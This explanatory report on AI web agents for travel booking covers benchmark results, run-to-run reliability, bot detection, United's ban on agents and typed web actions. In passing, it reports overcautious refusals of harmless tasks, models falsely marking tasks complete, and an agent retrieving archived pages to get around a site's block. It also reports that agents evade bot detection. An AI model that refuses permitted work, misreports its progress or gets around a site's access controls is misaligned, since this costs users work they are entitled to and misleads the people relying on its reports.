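A judge that grades item by item agreed with human graders much more often than one that gives a single overall verdict. The researchers had people grade 120 runs by Opus 4.6. In 92.6 percent of cases, the item-by-item judge agreed with them on whether the whole task had succeeded, compared with 75.2 percent for the single-verdict judge from Online-Mind2Web. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85 for the item-by-item judge and 0.51 for the single-verdict judge. The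 human graders failed about one in ten of the runs that the item-by-item judge passed. All of these runs came from one model, so the judge may be more or less accurate with others.

The scoring method would need to change before anyone used it for bookings. According to the *Odysseys* project page, an item passes if any step in the run satisfies it. That works for looking up a visa rule, but an agent that selected the correct hotel dates and then accidentally changed them could still get credit after booking the wrong dates.

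| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 | Average share of items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 10.5% | 38.4% |

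Opus 4.6 scored 44.5 percent overall, but its results varied widely by difficulty. It completed all but one of the easy tasks, which have at most five parts and involve two or three sites. Medium tasks have six to eight parts or involve at least four sites. Hard tasks exceed both limits, and one requires a tour of all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums with a game, transport and lodging at each stop.

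Comparing flights and hotels for the San Diego trip would probably count as an easy or medium task. Opus 4.6 was already fairly dependable on such tasks in early 2026, though no money was at stake and the agent never had to sign in.

### More steps, more time and more money

Many of the failures on hard tasks happened because the agent ran out of steps. The main test allowed 100. When the *Odysseys* researchers gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 200, its success rate rose from 44.5 to 76.5 percent. There was no sudden improvement at the end. It had reached 50.5 percent by step 120, 59.5 percent by step 150 and 67 percent by step 180. (The paper equates 44.5 percent with 86 of 200 tasks, but it should be 89.)

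Even with 200 steps allowed, 14.5 percent of the runs hit the limit. If all of those had eventually succeeded, Opus 4.6 would have completed 86 percent of the tasks. The remaining 14 percent failed for reasons that more steps would not have fixed.

A higher step limit helps only a model that is making progress. Of 76 hard tasks, Opus 4.6 had completed about 10 percent by step 100 and about 65 percent by step 200. Qwen 3.5 9B had completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200. It mostly switched back and forth between tabs, and only about a tenth of its runs used all the steps allowed.

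Almost no run succeeded within the first 15 steps with any model. The sample programs from Anthropic and OpenAI, which by default stop after ten and twenty rounds respectively, would cut off most planning tasks before they produced anything useful, unless the agent could take many actions per round. Someone who builds an AI travel agent from one of these programs and keeps the default limit might conclude that the model cannot plan a trip.

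The extra steps add a lot of time. Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and $2.50 to use 100 steps, so 200 would take around an hour at the same pace. GPT-5.4 was faster because it sent about two actions in each request to the harness, while Opus 4.6 always sent one. An hour may be acceptable for a holiday plan that someone can leave running, but it is less suitable for booking a fare that could change in the meantime.

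### How each model failed on Odysseys

Opus 4.6 tended to keep researching without producing what the user had asked for. It hit the 100-step limit on 39 percent of tasks. In 6 of the 12 runs where it met no rubric items, it collected information until time ran out and left the requested document empty.

Allowing more steps did not always get the task finished. When asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing rates at Arlo hotels for every weekend in May, then filtered Yankees home games on Ticketmaster. It never opened the pages with the prices and venue details, and it used all 200 steps without writing the plan. An agent that searched the same way on a booking task could compare San Diego hotels at length and never reserve a room.

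GPT-5.4 met no rubric items in seven of its runs. In four of those, it wrote a detailed and correct plan for the task, then stopped after a few steps, sometimes without having used the browser.

Both models did badly on tasks that repeated the same work for many places. On trips with 10 to 30 stops, they often got stuck in the first phase, such as collecting schedules, and never got to the flights or hotels. The researchers suggest dividing such tasks among several agents. A person planning a long trip could get some of the same benefit by asking for one city at a time.

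Some of the agents' workarounds were impressive but would be risky in a booking. When a website blocked access, Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved an old copy from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. It recovered a class schedule this way, but an archived hotel page could show a rate or room that is no longer available. GPT-5.4 had a safer workaround. In 23 runs where product pages failed to load properly, it found the stock status and sizes in the page's underlying code.

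### Why GPT-5.4 scored 33.5 percent on one test and 6.5 percent on the other

Sonnet 4.6 completed about a third of the tasks in both Odysseys and ClawBench. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 on Odysseys but far lower on ClawBench. ClawBench therefore cannot be five times as hard for every model, and something about its tasks or setup must have lowered GPT-5.4's score in particular.

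The difference between the tasks is one likely cause. GPT-5.4 could read public pages without signing in on Odysseys, but on ClawBench it had to create accounts, enter a person's details and commit to orders. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks with real consequences because of their safety policies. They do not count refusals by model, but refusals would lower a cautious model's score more on ClawBench, where nearly every task ends with a commitment of this kind.

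Stopping early also hurt GPT-5.4 much more on ClawBench. Its median run there made four tool calls, and the median number of messages its browser sent to any website was zero, so in at least half of its runs it probably never loaded a page. Early exits don't explain the whole gap with Sonnet 4.6, though. GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks in total, so it succeeded in at most 15 percent of the 68 runs it did not end itself, which is less than half of Sonnet 4.6's overall rate.

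The harnesses also differed. Odysseys gave the models a complete virtual desktop with Chrome, whereas ClawBench used OpenClaw, which has a fixed set of browser actions. In the Doodle task, which was to set up a meeting poll, GPT-5.4 could not find reliable controls for the calendar's time slots. It tried about a dozen scripts to get around the problem, then gave up and offered to use another scheduling site. GPT-5.4 might have done better with different tools, but the ones it had were sufficient for the task, since Qwen 3.5 completed it in the same harness after switching the calendar to month view.

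GPT-5.4's success rate on Odysseys rose from 33.5 to 60.1 percent when Lu, Xu and colleagues changed its harness in *Webwright*. They replaced the usual cycle of clicks with a terminal in which the model writes programs to control the browser. The new harness was also limited to 100 steps, but a single step could now fill in an entire form.

The researchers also added a completion check, because the model often marked tasks as finished when they were not. The model now had to run a final script from a clean start, keep screenshots and pass its own review before it could mark a task as finished. Some of the improvement may come from this check rather than from writing code. A booking agent would need a different version, because rerunning a purchase from the beginning could buy the tickets twice.

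*WildClawBench* (2026) found a smaller effect across a wider mix of computer tasks, where changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 18 points. On Odysseys, the new harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.6 points, almost exactly the gap between its Odysseys and ClawBench scores. For anyone choosing a travel agent product, results from the product itself are therefore more useful than a score for the model inside it, which may come from a very different harness.

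## Why the same request succeeds once and fails the next time

ClawBench gave each model one attempt at each task, so its scores don't show whether an agent that completed a booking once could do it again. Repeated runs often produce different results. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of a web page, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The model passed 52.5 percent of the tasks in each run, but 17.3 percent of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. About 24 went from pass to fail, and about 24 went from fail to pass.

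### Counting repeated successes

Testers rarely know an agent's true success rate on a task, so they have to estimate pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k) from recorded runs. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, uses n runs of a task, of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the n recorded runs, that contain only successes. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

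Suppose an agent attempts each of three bookings ten times. It completes the restaurant booking every time, the hotel booking eight times, and a combined flight and hotel booking twice.

| Task | Successes in 10 runs | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant table | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hotel room | 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Flights and hotel | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
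| Average | | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Pass^k can be calculated from the average success rate, without repeated runs, only if every task is equally difficult. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k is higher than the average raised to the k-th power. Here, 0.67^5 is 0.13, but pass^5 must be at least one third because the agent always completes the restaurant booking.

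*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and 25 percent in all eight runs, though it confusingly labels the second figure pass@8. If the runs were independent, with a 61 percent chance of success on every task, only about 2 percent of tasks would have succeeded all eight times.

The hotel's pass^5 of 0.22 is also lower than the 0.33 it would be if the success rate were known to be 80 percent. Ten runs only estimate that rate, and raising an uncertain estimate to the fifth power gives too high an answer on average. The counting formula corrects for this.

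Both formulas assume that one run does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption holds when earlier attempts leave everything outside the agent unchanged. A tester can reset a replica site after each run, but on a live site the first run may take the last refundable room.

### How small errors accumulate

An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete a 60-step booking about 55 percent of the time. To complete it 95 percent of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.91 percent of steps right, or make one mistake in roughly 1,170 steps.

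Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent can be 95 percent reliable on tasks of only about five steps. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the limit is about 51 steps. An improvement that is barely visible on one step therefore makes a tenfold difference to the length of the task.

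The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. Bookings don't quite meet any of these assumptions, and an agent can repair some of its errors. An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps but repairs nine of every ten errors would complete the 60-step booking 94 percent of the time.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, which required no planning. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. But if such a model has already bought flights for the wrong week, it may still look for a hotel in that week.

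Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a constant risk for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted software-task results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reasonably well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher's analysis suggested that the risk falls as the task continues.

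Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent cannot repair its errors, and makes them on 0.1 percent of steps on half of all travel sites and 3 percent on the other half. It completes 55 percent of 60-step bookings, as would an agent with a 1 percent error rate on every site. But it completes 46 percent of 120-step bookings, compared with 30 percent for the other agent. The risk per step seems to fall as bookings get longer, but only because nearly all the long bookings that succeed are on the easy sites.

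Repeated runs help distinguish these explanations, because runs of the same task agree more often when tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83 percent of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. An average success rate of 55 percent may therefore combine bookings that nearly always work with others that nearly always fail, and customers need to know which kind theirs is.

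The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that purchases require. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### The April 2026 reliability study

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested possible causes of this variation separately in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, in which agents operate office programs, system settings and browsers on a virtual desktop. When an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task ten times, it solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once (pass@10) but only about 36 percent every time (pass^10), so it solved about 42 percent on some attempts and failed them on others.

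A language model normally picks each word fragment partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The researchers first removed this randomness in three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely fragment. They also kept other work on the server from affecting the models' calculations. OpenCUA's pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent and UI-TARS's from 15.2 to 20.5 percent, but Qwen's fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent.

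The models still didn't repeat their successes reliably. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9 percent of individual runs, but it completed only 18.0 percent of tasks in all three runs (pass^3). Since its choices were no longer random, the remaining variation presumably came from the computer, such as a window that took longer to open. When each model reused a fixed plan that it had written from the instruction and the first screenshot, Qwen recovered most of its loss, but there was little further improvement.

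In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results varied even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. They attribute this partly to rounding in the model's arithmetic and to the way servers group requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. Randomness could also be useful, since one model solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4 percent at zero.

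An early difference matters more when a task offers more choices. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found the widest variation on complex tasks that involved several applications. Similarly, if the agent booking the San Diego trip starts on an airline's site in one run and an online travel agency's in the next, it sees different offers from then on.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested larger models in the remaining experiments. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

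| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs, revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

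The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar of application icons). None of them affected whether the task was possible, yet Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 20 fewer tasks. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. Travel sites change in more important ways between visits, with new offers, pop-ups and layouts, so agents' results may vary more on them than on a fixed desktop.

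Clearer instructions helped all three models. In one task, the user asked for a "note" on a slide. Kimi reasonably added a comment, but the checker looked for speaker notes. The researchers had GPT-5 read the checker's code and rewrite each instruction to remove such ambiguities. People then corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had made it too easy.

Some of the improvement came from rewriting instructions to match what the checker accepted instead of what the user asked for. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the faulty checker accepted exactly three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agent went from no successes in three runs to three successes, although a real customer would have received two addresses too few.

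Specific feedback helped even more. After a failed attempt, a simulated user explained what was wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times. With this feedback, the number of tasks Kimi completed reliably rose by a net 100, compared with 50 when it was told only that it had failed. But the simulated user knew the checker's criteria and gave feedback before anything was final, while a traveller might notice the wrong hotel only after paying for it.

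Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 but not Sonnet 4.6. The researchers compared successful and failed attempts, wrote a plan from them, and revised it after another set of runs. GPT-5 improved from 57.6 to 65.1 percent. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.3 to 63.2 percent with the first plan and only partly recovered with the second. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's plans were incomplete because their analysis missed changes the model made through code. A saved plan for a travel site could also be incomplete if it recorded the clicks but not why they worked.

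### Repeated runs on a shopping site

OSWorld's tasks are mostly desktop work, such as changing a font or editing a spreadsheet, and every run starts from the same state, so its percentages don't predict how often a flight booking would succeed. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on 187 tasks that are closer to a consumer purchase, including product searches, comparisons and checkouts on WebArena's shopping site. The table gives the results for their agent without extra memory or saved skills.

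| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |

Gemini and Qwen each solved 101 tasks at least once in three attempts, so they have the same pass@3 score. But Gemini solved 79 of those tasks every time, while Qwen solved only 72. GPT-5.4 mini was even less reliable, solving 87 tasks at least once but only 52 every time. The researchers immediately reran tasks when they identified a network fault or browser crash, so a customer would probably see more variation than this.

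Newer models still produce inconsistent results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reports that, across repeated runs of 50 tasks, the share of tasks with varying scores ranged from 18 percent for a GPT Sol model to 46 percent for a Claude Sonnet model. In a set of 87 tasks, 24 passed at least once but only 12 passed in all five runs. It is therefore hard to judge an agent from a recording of a successful booking without knowing how many attempts it took.

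### Making the San Diego request precise

The couple might write their request like this:

> Book us flights from Boston to San Diego on 3 May, back on the 10th, for under $900. Also get a refundable hotel for under $1,600.

A person would probably understand the request, but its wording leaves several choices open, so two careful people could book different trips. An agent may also make those choices differently each time.

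| Wording | Another reasonable interpretation | How the booking could change |
|---|---|---|
| "back on the 10th" | Leave San Diego on the evening of 10 May | They land in Boston on 11 May |
| "under $900" | $900 each, or $900 before bag charges | The flights cost more than the couple intended |
| "Boston" | Any airport near Boston | They fly from Providence |
| "refundable" | Refundable as credit, or only until an early deadline | They cannot get their money back when they need it |
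| "a hotel" | Any hotel in the San Diego area, with any beds | They get two single beds or a long journey into the city |
| "under $1,600" | $1,600 before taxes and fees | The final bill exceeds the budget |

A more precise version settles these points:

> Book economy flights for two adults from Boston Logan (BOS) to San Diego (SAN) on Monday 3 May 2027. Return on Monday 10 May, landing at Logan the same day. The total fare for both of us, including one carry-on bag each, must be under $900. Book one room with one double bed or larger, within the city of San Diego, from 3 to 10 May. The room total must be under $1,600, including taxes and any fees payable at the hotel. We must be able to cancel the room until at least 30 April for a full refund to our card. Do not add insurance or paid seats. Find flights and a room that meet every condition before paying for either. If you can't, stop and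 tell us which condition is the problem.

The last two sentences prevent the agent from buying the flights and then finding that every suitable hotel is over budget. They also stop it from relaxing a condition without telling the couple. The couple don't need to tell the agent how to sort the search results, because that shouldn't affect which offers are acceptable.

A request can be too specific. If the couple named a particular flight and it sold out, the task would become impossible, like those Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to correct. Conditions such as a latest arrival time or a maximum price let the agent look for another flight. Some ambiguities appear only during the search. If the only return flight within budget lands on 11 May, the agent needs to ask whether the date or the price matters more.

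Wording can affect whether an agent succeeds, even when the instruction is precise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, using five rewordings of each instruction with the same meaning. Many models were sensitive to the changes, although the newest generally did somewhat better. The models coped well with technical faults such as failed requests, so an agent that can handle a broken connection could still fail when an instruction is phrased unusually.

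Adding detail to a request may help a user more than paying for a better model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agents with different models, budgets and amounts of task information, and suggests prioritizing the information. This is easy for travel because the couple already know most of the missing details.

### How many trials a claim needs

Thirty successful bookings in a row sound like strong evidence, but they are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the calculation for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is

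1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes 30 out of 30 trial bookings, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 9.5 percent. An agent that failed that often would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 30.

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, for samples larger than 30 with no failures. It divides 3 by the number of trials to estimate the upper limit on the failure rate. For 300 bookings without a failure, that limit is about 1 percent. But with one failure in 30 trials, the rule doesn't apply, and the failure rate could be as high as 15 percent.

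The trials also have to resemble the bookings the claim covers. Thirty runs of one hotel booking on one site are weak evidence about flights, or about the same site after a redesign. Thirty different bookings, run once each, give a better estimate of the average success rate but don't show which bookings an agent can repeat. To measure both, a tester needs to run many different bookings several times each.

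Across 432 combinations of agent settings and tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes about 54 percent of the variation in scores to differences between runs of the same combination. Even with five runs per combination, the uncertainty around the average scores remained wide.

A difference of a few points between two models on ClawBench is weak evidence that one is better. Even on a much larger coding test, with 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They recommend calculating before the test how many runs are needed to detect the smallest difference that would matter.

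Undetected failures make all of these limits too optimistic. If the grader overlooks a non-refundable rate, for example, the run counts as a success. Large tests are also expensive. Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per task on ClawBench, so 299 runs would cost about $2,250, excluding the cost of checking the results. A company selling a booking agent can afford that, but someone planning one holiday will have to rely on other people's tests.

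## Websites that block or forbid agents, and the direct interfaces offered instead

A website may block an agent that could have filled in its flight form perfectly. Checks for automated visitors stopped eight of the 26 failed ClawBench runs that the researchers read closely. A better model won't necessarily fix this, because the site's owner wants to keep such visitors out. A seller can also forbid agents in its terms without having a reliable way to detect them. That can be worse for a traveller than a block, because the agent may complete the booking and leave the traveller with a ticket that the airline can cancel.

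### How sites detect and stop agents

The most visible barrier is the CAPTCHA. Signing in can also stop an agent, because the site may send a code to the customer's phone, and the agent can't continue until the customer passes it on. Sites also use filters that slow down or refuse traffic that looks automated.

Sellers have good reasons for these defences. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that the abilities that let an agent book a trip also help people who buy up tickets for resale or try stolen passwords on many accounts. A seller that wants to admit customers' agents but block these people has to find out who is visiting.

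Some methods of controlling agents' access rely on agents to identify themselves. A site can publish a file named robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may read. Under a newer scheme, Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests cryptographically so that the site can confirm which agent it is. Both are voluntary, and many agents don't identify themselves. Sites often can't recognize an agent by its browser or internet address either, because many agents use the same browser software as people, and some run on the customer's own computer.

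Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether agents can be identified by their behaviour. They built a website that recorded how visitors used it, and ran seven agents on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and each made about 1,000 runs. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

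Every agent completed the mock flight form, which had text boxes, date pickers, drop-down menus and other controls typical of travel sites. The agents typically took no more than three minutes per task, although one, Skyvern, needed up to ten for the flight. The researchers built the site to observe agents, not to stop them, so the result doesn't give a success rate for real bookings. But it means that when one of these agents fails to book a flight, the form itself may not be the problem.

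The agents differed from the students in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. For example, some pasted text into a box all at once or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Technical details of the browser were less useful because several agents shared them. A classifier trained on the recorded behaviour detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection, which many websites use, detected only one.

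That comparison favours the researchers' classifier because it was trained on the same seven agents using the same pages. A commercial service has to work on sites that are new to it, without turning away real customers. Some customers, such as people who use assistive software, may type and scroll quite differently from the 56 undergraduates. Still, Cloudflare's result suggests that an agent can often use a site whose owner would rather exclude it, so reaching the payment page is not evidence that the seller allows agents.

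When a CAPTCHA or phone code stops an agent on a site that allows agents, the simplest solution is for the user to complete that step. If the seller forbids agents, the user should make the whole booking themselves or choose another seller.

### United's ban on AI agents

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travellers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse as examples of agents that consumers use for shopping. United was the first US airline to introduce such a ban, according to *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026).

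United's contract of carriage, which passengers accept when they buy a ticket, now prohibits "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket", according to *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026). It also prohibits passengers from using them to buy other products or services from United.

United's definition of an AI agent covers assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act even partly on their own, whether or not a person supervises or approves what they do. An approval step therefore doesn't make a booking acceptable. A tool that filled in the form and left the passenger to press "Pay now" would probably still count as an agent.

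*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United has also reserved the right to cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent makes or modifies. The San Diego couple could receive a genuine confirmation from United in December, lose their seats in April, and have to buy new ones at a higher fare. The same could happen if they booked the flights themselves and then asked an agent to change a seat.

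It is less clear whether an agent may search for United flights. *United to AI Booking Bots* (Dundas, 2026) reports that AI can still find a United flight but can't book it, which fits the wording of the contract. However, United's website has separate terms, which let search engines index public pages but require AI agents to have written permission, according to *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026). An agent without written permission may therefore break the website's terms just by opening the site to compare fares.

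Using an online travel agency doesn't avoid the ban, because United says it will also restrict agents "indirectly via travel agencies and aggregators" (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026).

The announcement gives three reasons for the ban:

- Customers who share their passwords with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information.
- An agent may make purchases, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles when the customer did not intend it to.
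- Automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person has to acknowledge that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

The evidence supports the concern about unintended purchases. In the newer ClawBench test, the judge confirmed the contents of fewer than half of the best agent's final requests. The check-in rule is a weaker reason to ban bookings, because passengers could let an agent buy the ticket and still check in themselves. The password problem depends on how the agent signs in. A customer can enter the password without showing it to the agent, but an agent working in a signed-in browser can still reach the account.

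United may also have commercial reasons. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), a post based on the CBS News report, quotes Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst at Atmosphere Research Group. He thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, besides Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents can make a great many of them.

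### What other travel companies allow

Cross reports that Southwest has built a plug-in that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and continue to its website. Delta has its own assistant, Delta Concierge, which can make and change bookings once a customer signs in. Delta has no partnership that lets outside agents book directly. Cross describes those agents as locked out, but the lack of a partnership doesn't mean that Delta's contract bans them.

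American Airlines has rules that could apply to agents, although they don't mention AI. Its *Addendum to Governing Travel Agency Agreements (GTAA)* covers unaccredited intermediaries that use American's fares to shop, and potentially to book, for individual customers. That might include a company that runs a booking agent for many travellers, but it is less clear whether it includes one traveller's own browser agent.

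Booking.com and Expedia have apps inside chatbots. They evidently want customers who start in a chatbot, but that doesn't mean they let browser agents use their ordinary websites. Before an agent pays for anything, the user should check the seller's current terms for rules on automated access. United changed its terms in a single day, so an agent's successful booking in October is weak evidence that the same booking was allowed in December.

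### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An appeals court has overturned a ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agents on Amazon, an important win for supporters of customers' agents. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and the two companies have argued publicly about this since November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). A court had temporarily barred the agents in March 2026 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*).

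The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool broke computer-hacking laws by accessing Amazon's servers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was visiting the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

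The court also said the order "would impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). This is a strong argument for travel too. People have long asked assistants, relatives and travel agents to book for them. An agent that works for the customer can compare several airlines, whereas an airline's own assistant has little reason to recommend a rival's cheaper flight.

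Sellers can reply that they bear some of the costs when an agent searches excessively or books the wrong thing. Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users for now, but Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the underlying lawsuit would continue.

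The court was deciding whether a temporary order should stand while the case continued, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar this kind of traffic. The ruling also doesn't protect passengers from United's ban, because Amazon's claim relied on computer-hacking laws, whereas United relies on a contract that the passenger has accepted. A passenger whose agent breaks that contract could lose the ticket even if the agent's visit to the website was legal.

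### Travel apps inside chatbots

A travel company's app inside a chatbot avoids some of these problems, because the company has chosen to provide it. The user connects the app and asks for a hotel, and the chatbot can show the company's own results and prices, with buttons for booking. The chatbot doesn't have to get past the website's defences or find the right day on its calendar.

In July 2026, the travel news site Skift tested apps from Booking.com, Expedia and the tour seller Viator. *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) reports that Claude found and used the apps with little trouble. ChatGPT repeatedly failed to use them or responded that it couldn't, even after the testers had connected them. All three apps worked in ChatGPT only after extra prompting.

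These tests are several months old, and both chatbots may have changed since. The problem is still worth checking for, because a chatbot that skips the app can answer from general knowledge or a web search instead. Its hotel suggestions might look just as convincing but not reflect current prices or availability. A user can reduce this risk by naming the app in the request and checking that the results show the company's name and a booking button.

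For the San Diego trip, an app could find refundable hotels and let the couple book one themselves. This would be slower than full automation, but they could notice a non-refundable rate before paying. They would still need to compare other sellers, because each app shows only what its own company offers.

### Typed actions instead of clicks

A direct interface can let an agent skip web pages altogether. Jiang and colleagues argue that websites should offer agents typed actions, which are named operations with specified inputs and results. They call their version "web verbs". On the Alaska Airlines site, a single typed action could carry out a whole flight search, while a click might only open the departure-date calendar.

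For the couple's flights, the agent might call an action named "search flights" with these inputs:

- origin: BOS
- destination: SAN
- departure: 3 May 2027
- return: 10 May 2027
- adults: 2

The site would return a list of flights, each with its times and total fare in separate fields. A second action could book one of them, provided the total stays under $900, and return a booking reference. The agent could no longer select 4 May by misclicking, but it could still enter the wrong date, or misunderstand the request and set the limit at $900 per person.

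Jiang and colleagues give an example in which typed actions also improve the planning. A user going to Anchorage wants to visit two museums a day for three days and asks for hotels ranked by their total distance from all the museums. The agent with typed actions wrote a short program that looked up the distance between every hotel and every museum, added up the distances for each hotel, and sorted the totals. A browser agent given the same task never calculated the totals needed for the ranking.

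The researchers also cite CUGA, an IBM agent that completed 61.7 percent of all WebArena tasks but only 35.4 percent of those that involved more than one site. This fits their view that long sequences of clicks break down across sites, although tasks involving several sites may be harder for other reasons too.

The researchers' own prototype had actions for more than ten websites and completed every one of more than 100 complex tasks. This is encouraging, but they built the actions and assembled the tasks themselves, so we can't infer how often typed actions would fail on requests nobody had prepared for.

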